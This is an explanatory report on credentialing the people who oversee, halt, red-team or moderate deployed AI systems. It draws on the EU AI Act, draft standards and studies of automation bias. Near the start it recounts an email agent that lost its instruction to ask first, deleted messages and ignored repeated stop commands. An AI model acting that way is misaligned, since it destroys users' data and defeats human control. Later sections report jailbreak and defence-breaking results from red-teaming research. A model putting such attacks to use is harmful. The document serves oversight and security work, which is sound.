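# Credentialing the humans who must intervene on deployed AI systems

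## What a credential for AI interveners is, and what the law asks

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) systems often assign people to correct the systems' output, overrule the systems or shut them down. A credential is a formal statement that a person is fit for this work. Pilots, surgeons and crane operators have for decades carried credentials that an employer or inspector can ask to see, but people who intervene in AI systems mostly have nothing comparable. Legislators have begun to require these people to be competent without specifying how to establish their competence.

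A small incident from February 2026 illustrates what intervening on an AI system can involve. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, had connected an OpenClaw agent (software that carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step direction) to her email and told it to ask before acting. This had worked for weeks in a test inbox (Goldman 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*), but in her real inbox the agent began deleting messages. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this to context compaction, in which the software condenses its record of earlier exchanges to save space. The instruction to seek approval was lost in that step. Repeated commands to stop had no effect. Yue could not halt the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it, according to the post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director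 Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

Yue knew the subject professionally, had the authority to stop the agent, and noticed the problem while some of the loss could still be prevented. A written exam would have tested her knowledge but not whether she could reach a working control, which decided the outcome. The weeks in the test inbox never revealed the fault, which is also a reason for caution about relying on such trials.

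In that episode Yue was an emergency intervener, a person who must halt an AI system or take over from it while harm is under way. An overseer monitors an AI system in use and overrides its outputs when needed, as a loan officer might when reviewing automated credit decisions. A red-teamer deliberately tries to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its developers can fix the weakness. A content moderator judges whether material or user conduct breaks the rules, including what people type into AI systems and what the systems produce. One employee may hold several of these roles, and in small organisations this will often be unavoidable.

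### Certificates, certifications and licences

People use the terms for credentials loosely, and sellers of training have little reason to be more precise. A certificate of completion records that someone finished a course. It is issued by whoever ran the course, which may be an employer, a training firm or, quite often, the company that sells the AI system. Many courses don't end in a test, and the certificate can look the same whether or not there was one.

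A certification is a statement by a certifying body, after an assessment, that a person meets a defined standard. It is usually valid for a limited period. The certifying body may be a professional association, an examination company or the vendor of the product concerned. The standard should exist in writing before the assessment, and candidates should be able to fail. A credential that does not meet both conditions is only a certificate of completion.

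A licence is a credential that a person must hold to do the work legally. A public authority issues it, or a professional body empowered by statute. Its legal force distinguishes it from other credentials, but it is not necessarily harder to obtain. A state can require only a form and a fee for a licence, while a voluntary certification may require days of practical examination.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifying body is competent and impartial. The accreditor examines the body and its procedures, not the individual candidates. DAkkS in Germany and UKAS in Britain are the national accreditors, and they assess bodies that certify people against the international standard ISO/IEC 17024. Accreditation gives an employer who cannot inspect the exams a reason to believe that the certifying body treats candidates alike and does not sell passes. It is weaker evidence that candidates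 who pass will do good work on a particular AI system.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test result as a measure of ability to do the job. It applies to a particular interpretation of a score, so a test can be valid for one purpose and poor for another. Suppose an insurer gives its claims handlers forty questions on the known weaknesses of a fraud-detection model. A high score is decent evidence that a handler knows the weaknesses. The insurer would need more evidence, such as a record of how high and low scorers dealt with real errors, to treat the score as a sign that the handler will catch a wrong fraud flag late on a busy afternoon.

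Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A system that is nearly always right gives the person overseeing it very little reward for checking. A handler who can define automation bias may still be subject to it, so a credential that tests only the definition is weak evidence that the handler will check outputs adequately.

### The overseer in the EU AI Act

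The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It distinguishes the provider, the organisation that develops and supplies an AI system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Its human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that fall into this category, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, can also count as high-risk.

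Article 14 starts with the provider. On the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build those measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14(4) then sets out five abilities. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

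- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, above all where the system recommends decisions that people then take;
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
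- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, meaning a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm.

This list is a reasonable starting point for an overseers' syllabus, but the legal duty concerns the system. A provider can meet it by supplying a usable interface, good documentation and a working stop function, even if nobody at the deployer ever learns to operate them. The paragraph also sets no time limit for an overseer to do any of the five.

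The second ability requires only awareness of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the consequences of writing this psychological concept into law and describe the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. Providers have to enable awareness of the bias, but overseers check outputs or let them through in the deployer's offices, under the deployer's workload and targets.

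Article 26(2), as given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and the necessary support. The 2026 amendments to the Act left this wording unchanged, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. A credential can be evidence of competence and training, but only the employer can provide authority and support. An overseer who needs a manager's approval for every shutdown does not meet the requirement, however good their certification.

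Other paragraphs of Article 26 also affect the overseer's job. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk, even when staff use it as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Someone on the staff has to recognise when this duty applies, but the article places the duty on the organisation and does not assign it to the overseer or any other individual. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If those logs record overrides and stops, an assessor could use them to see how an overseer has behaved.

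Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by features such as the face. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is wide because police and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology.

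The Act does not name an examination, a certifying body or a pass standard for any of these people. It does create a system of outside assessors, the conformity assessment bodies, but they assess AI systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, sorts these bodies by the types of AI they are competent to examine. A certificate from one of them is evidence about a product, not about a deployer's staff.

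There is a case for leaving the standard open, because the Act covers both recruitment software and medical devices. The competence "necessary" for one is of little use for the other, so a single EU examination would probably have tested generalities. The drawback is that each deployer judges its own people and has an interest in finding them competent. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that in practice compliance teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show who has the authority to intervene, but not whether that person would notice a fault. A deployer who has to answer a regulator would do better with a record of what each overseer did when tested.

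### What changed in July 2026

As of December 2026, none of these oversight duties applies. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI in regulated products under Annex I from 2 August 2028.

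Even then, the Act's requirements will not cover every high-risk system. A system already on the market or in service before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so once one unit is lawfully on the market in time, later units of unchanged design are exempt too. A bank that in 2029 buys a credit-scoring system first sold in the EU in 2027 would thus appear to owe no duty under Article 26(2), even if the people overseeing the system are new. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

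The amending regulation moves AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime and directs the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. The Commission must carry over all of Chapter III, Section 2, which includes Article 14, but the requirements it must carry over do not include Article 26. For an AI-controlled industrial robot, the provider's duty under Article 14 to make oversight possible should therefore still apply, but the deployer's duty under Article 26 to assign competent people may not, unless workplace safety law imposes a similar one.

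The regulation also weakened the duty on AI literacy, the general understanding of AI that Article 4 expects of staff. The original wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *AI Literacy* questions and answers, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of it. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. According to the recitals, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies most.

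Article 4 has never required a certificate, though training vendors have sometimes presented one as the way to comply. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* quotes the Commission on the earlier, stricter duty: "There is no need for a certificate". An internal record of training was enough. But Article 4 concerns staff in general, and its relaxation does not extend to Article 26(2). A deployer that has met its literacy duty with an hour of online slides has not yet shown that its overseers are competent.

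The Commission's task of writing guidelines on the Act now also covers how to apply Article 26. Those guidelines could describe what counts as necessary competence, so a body that sets up a credential before they appear should expect to revise it.

### Standards still in draft

Technical standards usually supply the detail that an EU law leaves out. If the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, the standard becomes "harmonised", and a provider that follows it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. EN 18229-1 used to be the most relevant standard for human oversight. While it was in development, VDE, a German electrical engineering association, described it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and expected it to have providers state competency requirements for designated people in the instructions for use.

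That description is out of date. The draft listed in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* covers only logging and remains unpublished. Human oversight has moved to a separate Part 3, whose table of contents appears in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN, the German standards institute, issued the Part 3 draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October.

Several headings in Part 3 deal with points that Article 14 barely covers. There are clauses on the reaction timeframe, on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, on training material, and on testing for automation bias, which goes beyond awareness of it. The draft also sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. A credential could usefully adopt the same division, since reviewing last week's decisions and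 watching a live system are different jobs. However, competency requirements have a separate heading only for the manual reviewers of biometric identifications. Other overseers may well have to rely on the provider's instructions.

The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also a draft. It reached the stage at which national standards bodies vote in November 2025, and was open to comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. ISO/IEC describe it as guidance on the human control and monitoring of AI systems for organisations of all types. Such guidance can inform a syllabus, but it contains no requirements that a certifying body could use to pass or fail candidates.

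Standards can specify the competence a job requires. A draft European standard, iTeh Standards' *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), does this for AI ethicists and completed its public enquiry in December 2025. No equivalent appears to be planned for people who oversee AI systems outside biometrics.

### The American suggestion

In the United States, certification of AI operators appears in a voluntary document, the Playbook that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes with its AI Risk Management Framework. Under operator proficiency, in the copy at myctrl.tools, the Playbook suggests that organisations develop "certification procedures for operating AI systems within defined contexts of use", together with information about what falls outside the system's operational boundaries. This is more specific than anything in Articles 14 or 26.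 It ties the credential to a context, so an overseer certified on a hospital's triage tool would not be certified on the same vendor's billing software. But NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, and both the framework and the Playbook are due for revision.

The suggested actions in NIST's companion profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), as listed in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3*, include certification programmes that test people's proficiency in managing the risks of these systems. They also include testing human proficiency separately from the AI's capabilities. Separate tests matter because if an examiner scores only the joint result of a person and a good system, a candidate who approves everything will do well, and the weakness won't show until the system is wrong.

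Binding rules on the people themselves do exist for one kind of machine: Germany and California both regulate the staff who supervise driverless vehicles.

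## What overseers must be able to do

The EU's AI Act does not define the competence overseers need, so anyone setting up a credential has to work it out from the job. The usual method is job analysis. The analyst watches and interviews people who do the work, studies records of past mistakes, and lists the decisions an overseer makes, the cues available for each one, the errors that matter and the skill each decision needs. This list should be written before any exam questions, because examiners otherwise tend to test whatever is easy to ask about.

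### A radiologist checking an AI's scan readings

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for human oversight that grew out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany. One of its worked cases is a radiologist who reads head CT scans with an AI tool. The tool looks for bleeding and other acute findings, moves suspicious scans up the worklist, highlights regions of the image, gives a probability score and can draft the report. The radiologist is free to ignore all of this output. The table draws largely on the paper to arrange this case as a job analysis.

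| Decision | Cues | Error that matters | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which scan to read first | The AI's priority flag, the referral, the time of arrival | A bleed that the AI did not flag waits in the queue | Judging urgency without the flag |
| Whether to accept a finding | The image, the highlighted region, the score, earlier scans | The radiologist accepts a harmless calcification as a bleed, or dismisses a real bleed | Reading head CT unaided |
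| Whether the tool suits this scan | Blurring from movement, signs of surgery, an unfamiliar scanner | The radiologist trusts a score that means little for this kind of image | Knowing this tool's limits |
| What the report should say | The AI's draft, the radiologist's own findings | A wrong sentence reaches the treating doctor | Checking text against image |
| Whom to alert | The severity of the finding, hospital protocol, repeated AI errors | The right diagnosis arrives late, or a recurring fault goes unreported | Escalating promptly |

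Skill in reading scans covers only part of this table. In the first row, the AI fails without showing anything on the screen, so a radiologist who carefully checks every flag can still miss the failure. The third row depends on the product, so a hospital that changes vendors would have to reassess its staff on it. The last row depends on the hospital. An analyst also has to weight the rows by harm, because a missed bleed can delay surgery, while a needless second look takes a few minutes.

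### Demands and layers

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires an overseer who is able to act and an action that is feasible at that moment. A course can improve detection and interpretation, but it can't supply missing information or make an infeasible action feasible.

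The framework also distinguishes three demands on the overseer, each harder than the one before. A handover means taking over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the AI server goes down, for example, the radiologist must know which scans it had processed and be able to read the rest without it. Error detection means recognising a bad output while the system appears to be working normally, and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means correcting the wrong outputs and leaving the right ones alone, so that the person and the AI together do better than either would separately. Someone who completely distrusts the tool could be excellent at handovers but fail badly at synergy.

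The competence overseers need also differs between layers of oversight. The reporting radiologist works in the real-time layer, on one patient at a time, and must read images well despite interruptions. In the systemic layer, senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers review weeks of results for drift or for errors concentrated in one group of patients. They need knowledge of auditing and incident investigation, and the authority to restrict or suspend the tool. Compliance officers and regulators check the tool's use against the law and the contract, which takes regulatory knowledge and hardly any skill with scans. An employer can learn little from a certificate that says "AI overseer, radiology" without naming the layer.

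The paper applies the template from its conceptual framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and diagnosis, and doing so exposed problems. In the hiring case, for example, two people shared the oversight duty in a way that let each leave it to the other. But nobody has yet shown that organisations using the framework have fewer failures. The framework is a good way to structure a job analysis but offers little guidance on where to set a pass mark.

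### Sensitivity and the threshold for acting

Error detection is the demand an examiner can most easily quantify. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat it as a signal detection task, a concept psychologists developed for people who must pick out a signal from a similar background. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies language models as overseers, but its definitions suit human overseers equally well. A hit is when the overseer rejects a wrong output, and a false alarm is when the overseer rejects a good one.

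Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. An overseer who catches 70% of the errors and wrongly overrides 10% of the good outputs will catch 14 errors, miss 6, and make 98 needless overrides. Only one override in eight is justified, although most people would call a 70% catch rate respectable. Errors are so rare here that even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more needless overrides than correct ones.

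Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from good ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.8. An overseer who guesses has a d′ of zero. The calculation assumes that the overseer's sense that something is wrong follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad outputs, which is a convenient approximation.

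The threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before acting. Its usual measure, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. In the example, c is about 0.38, and a positive value means the overseer leans towards letting outputs through. Two people with the same d′ can behave very differently if their thresholds differ, as in the first three rows below, which all have a d′ of 1.8.

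| Threshold for overriding | Errors caught, of 20 | Needless overrides, of 980 | Outputs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 20 | 96.8% |
| Middle (the example) | 14 | 98 | 89.6% |
| Low | 18 | 294 | 70.4% |
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |

On plain accuracy the candidate who approved everything would come top, so examiners have to report hits and false alarms separately.

The table also shows why an employer should help to set the threshold. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches six more errors but adds 78 needless overrides, or 13 for each error. Moving to the low threshold catches another four errors, with 49 more needless overrides for each. Finding one brain haemorrhage may justify 49 second looks, but saving a bank €20 would not justify blocking 49 customers' cards. Nobody can derive the right threshold from skill alone, and a certifying body can't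 fairly fail a candidate for choosing the wrong one unless it has told candidates how serious each kind of error is.

Thresholds can also shift without the overseer noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme linked some of the words in a puzzle. Some worked alone, and others had help simulated from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to declare the theme present than people who worked alone. The threshold of people who got tools for exploring the evidence, but no recommendation, did not differ significantly from that of people who worked alone. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts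 are as susceptible to the shift as novices. Their participants were lay people solving word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about experts, but it is a reason to measure the threshold of experienced candidates too.

Something similar may happen in clinics. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists subconsciously change their threshold when an AI sorts scans by risk, because their reading list then contains more cancers than usual.

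### Skill at the task itself

The broadest evidence on whether people improve an AI's results is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. The meta-analysis compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. Combining the two brought a gain of 0.46 standard deviations where people outperformed the AI on their own, but a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better alone.

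In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was right 73% of the time both at recognising birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81% on the birds alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The type of participant made no significant difference across the experiments they analysed, which counts against any credential that relies on job titles. Comparing a candidate's unaided score with the AI's score on the same cases looks more informative.

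Newer AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the authors checked only small samples by hand, so individual figures may contain mistakes. Both analyses also average over all kinds of error, so neither can settle whether an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy is still worth having because they prevent a rare disaster.

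Experiments that give people deliberately wrong advice come closer to the overseer's job. The clearest is a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, readers at every level of experience rated roughly 80% of the mammograms correctly. With wrong suggestions, accuracy rose with experience but stayed below half: 19.8% for the least experienced, 24.8% for the middle group and 45.5% for the most experienced. The AI was simulated and erred far more often than a hospital would presumably tolerate, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary practice.

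Smaller studies also mostly suggest that less experienced readers are more easily misled by AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. False alarms from the AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share among very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback reduced radiography students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that, in a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, those further along in training were much less prone to automation bias, though the sample was small and the cases were written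 descriptions without images.

Some of the automation bias in the wider literature may come from participants with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used domain experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. But the mammography result shows that specialists doing a familiar task can be biased too.

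People who know their subject also do better in usage data from coding agents (AI systems that write and run software). Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached a verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up on 19% of their troubled sessions without writing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. An "expert" here is someone who knows the problem and need not be a programmer. For example, an accountant who can say which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Claude rated users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether they corrected it, so the ratings are not fully independent of how the sessions went.

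Across all sessions, most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. In the mammography study, the larger gain came between moderately and very experienced readers. The level of expertise a credential should require therefore seems to depend on the task, and a certifying body would need evidence from its own field before deciding that basic competence is enough.

### Knowledge of the particular system

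Few studies have directly tested whether knowing one system's weaknesses makes someone a better overseer. The nearest evidence concerns familiarity with AI tools in general. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) covers 259 clinicians, 78 of whom had used decision-support software in practice. Adding AI predictions lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points in this group and by 12 points among the others. When the AI withheld its less certain predictions, the experienced group recovered all of its lost accuracy, while the others recovered only 3 points. Perhaps the experienced clinicians understood that a withheld prediction did not mean the patient was healthy. The study can't confirm this because it measured experience with a single yes-or-no question.

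People supervise Claude Code, a coding agent, differently as they gain experience with it, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Newer users let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and the figure rose to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

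Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the logs don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many harmful actions they let pass. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. For a certifying body, then, the number of approvals or interruptions in someone's log is poor evidence of skill until an assessor knows which were warranted.

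### Warnings about automation bias

Telling people about automation bias is easy, but there is little evidence that it works. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even when told that the system was unreliable.

A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who had already had training in AI. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Average accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The trial shows that training of this kind is not enough, but it included no untrained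 doctors, so it can't show how much worse they would have done. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes the benefits of training as inconsistent.

Warnings could also make people reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less often (3.9% against 9.0%) but were no more likely to accept correct advice. In both groups, rejecting correct advice was the more common mistake. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the comparison doesn't show what a course would achieve. But an exam made up entirely of wrong AI outputs would reward candidates for distrusting every output.

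### Practice, with and without feedback

Benk and Miller gave participants ten practice puzzles with feedback, then ten test puzzles without it. Sensitivity rose between the two phases in every group, most of all among people who had explored the evidence without a recommendation. No group practised without feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effects of feedback and repetition. People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their threshold between the phases. Practice can evidently improve sensitivity and bias judgement at the same time, which is another reason to track both sensitivity and threshold in training.

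Overseers can get worse at catching dangerous actions just by reviewing many requests. In an experiment behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's requests to run commands. Once in each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of a request. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. Nearly all of those requests were presumably harmless, so testers learned from each approval that approving was safe.

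An automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human check to the filter would have helped very little. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing manual approval with the filter, and the testers had no real project to protect. The company also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so their sensitivity cannot be calculated. Still, the study's design alone is unlikely to explain such a low catch rate.

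### What the interface and the employer control

Ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Their skill is presumably the same in both cases. Plans come up less often and are easier to assess as a whole, and people may have more opinions about them. Whatever the reason, the form in which overseers receive a decision seems to affect how closely they examine it.

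The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. An interface that asks for one click to accept and a written justification to override will therefore tend to make everyone who uses it, certified or not, less likely to override.

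Research reported in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that both doctors and laypeople also deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes a way to measure automation bias by counting the cases in which a wrong AI output overturns a person's correct first answer. An employer can do this only if the software records the overseer's judgement before showing the AI's output.

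Time also limits what overseers can do. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers. These were four small workshops, so they show what overseers ask for, but not whether providing it improves detection.

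### Competences in order of evidence

The ranking below is a judgement, since few of these studies compared one competence with another. A person can learn, from best supported to least:

1. The underlying task, well enough to do it without the AI. Controlled experiments in several specialties and the 2024 meta-analysis support this, although experience reduces automation bias without removing it.
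2. Recovering when the system runs into trouble. The support is a large body of usage data from one company and one kind of work.
3. Telling wrong outputs from good ones through practice with feedback. Sensitivity rose in the one experiment described here, but every group in it practised with feedback, so repetition alone may explain the gain.
4. The limits of the particular system. The job analysis makes the need obvious, but the evidence is indirect.
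5. Keeping to a threshold that fits the costs of each error. Signal detection theory explains why this matters, and no study here shows that a course can teach it.
6. Facts about automation bias. People who had received warnings or AI training still followed wrong advice.

The interface or the employer has to supply, in the same order:

1. A correction that takes no more effort than an approval.
2. A chance for the overseer to judge before seeing the AI's answer.
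3. A division of labour in which the person and the AI handle different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results with this arrangement in 2026, but could not show that it was the cause.
4. Few enough decisions per session that approving does not become a habit.
5. Time, a clear role and the authority to act. The law and the framework both require these, and hardly anyone has measured how much each contributes.

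## What red-teamers and content moderators must be able to do

Red-teamers and content moderators need different exams. An examiner can count an overseer's hits and false alarms because somebody knows which outputs were wrong, but a red-teamer has to find failures that nobody has listed, so there is no answer key. Content moderators have written rules, which work something like an answer key. The hard part of their job is applying those rules consistently to thousands of cases and escalating the few that are dangerous.

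### The red-teamer's skills

Red-teamers must be able to judge a model's answers to know whether an attack has worked. A language model may confidently describe a laboratory procedure that a chemist would recognise as useless but a layperson would report as a serious failure. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) concluded from Microsoft's own testing that fields such as medicine and cybersecurity needed specialists, and that harms that depend on language or culture needed people who knew that language or culture.

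Inventing attacks is harder to teach than subject knowledge. Known attacks circulate publicly and developers train their models against them, so a red-teamer who only repeats them mostly measures how thorough that training was. A good red-teamer changes approach when a method fails and follows up odd behaviour that others would ignore.

Red-teamers also have to judge how severe each problem is, because a developer can't fix everything at once. But people judge severity differently. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had crowd workers make almost 39,000 attacks on language models. When several people rated the same conversations, they often disagreed about whether the attack had succeeded, let alone how bad the result was.

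Reporting a failure so that others can reproduce it takes some statistics. A language model's answers vary, so an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, a developer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing it work, and may close the report as a mistake. The developer would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A usable report therefore includes the model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the number of successes.

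Finally, red-teamers must be able to stay within authorised limits, which includes knowing when to stop and ask. The client and the red-teamer agree beforehand which systems, accounts and data the test may touch. The same actions may be a crime outside those limits, and an AI agent the red-teamer is using can cross them without anyone deciding to.

### Experts, crowds and automated tools

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had limited automated attacks to single-digit success rates. The red-teamers could converse over several turns, while the automated attacks had a single message, so the gap reflects the format as well as human skill.

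*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), by Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges hosted by the security company Dreadnode. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although only 5.2% of users automated anything. Automation worked best on tasks that rewarded systematic search. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, users who succeeded manually did so about five times faster. Users who can write an automated attack are probably more skilled, which would inflate automation's measured advantage.

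*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences. Automated attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Together, more than 500 people competing for prizes also defeated every defence they faced. The original tests had evidently been too easy, and a red-teamer who ran only those tests would have passed the defences.

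Crowds help partly because they contain a few exceptional people. In early 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a filter. Earlier participants had spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it without breaking it completely. Four of the 339 new participants got through all eight levels. An employer who hired one of the 339 at random would have had about a 1% chance of getting one of those four. So if one competent red-teamer finds no flaws in a system, that is weak evidence that it is safe.

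These studies don't compare people who hold certificates with people who don't, so they can't show whether any credential identifies the few who succeed. They also used models and tools from 2024 and 2025. Automated attackers have improved since then, and red-teamers must now be able to direct them and check their findings.

### What the certificates test

Most established certificates for this kind of work come from penetration testing, or breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission. OffSec's OSCP is the best-known practical one. Candidates get just under 24 hours to attack machines on an exam network and another 24 hours to submit a written report. This tests persistence, method and reporting far better than a questionnaire. CREST, a membership body for security companies, examines individuals at several levels and separately accredits the companies that employ them. CompTIA's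 PenTest+ exam takes under three hours and combines multiple-choice questions with simulated tasks.

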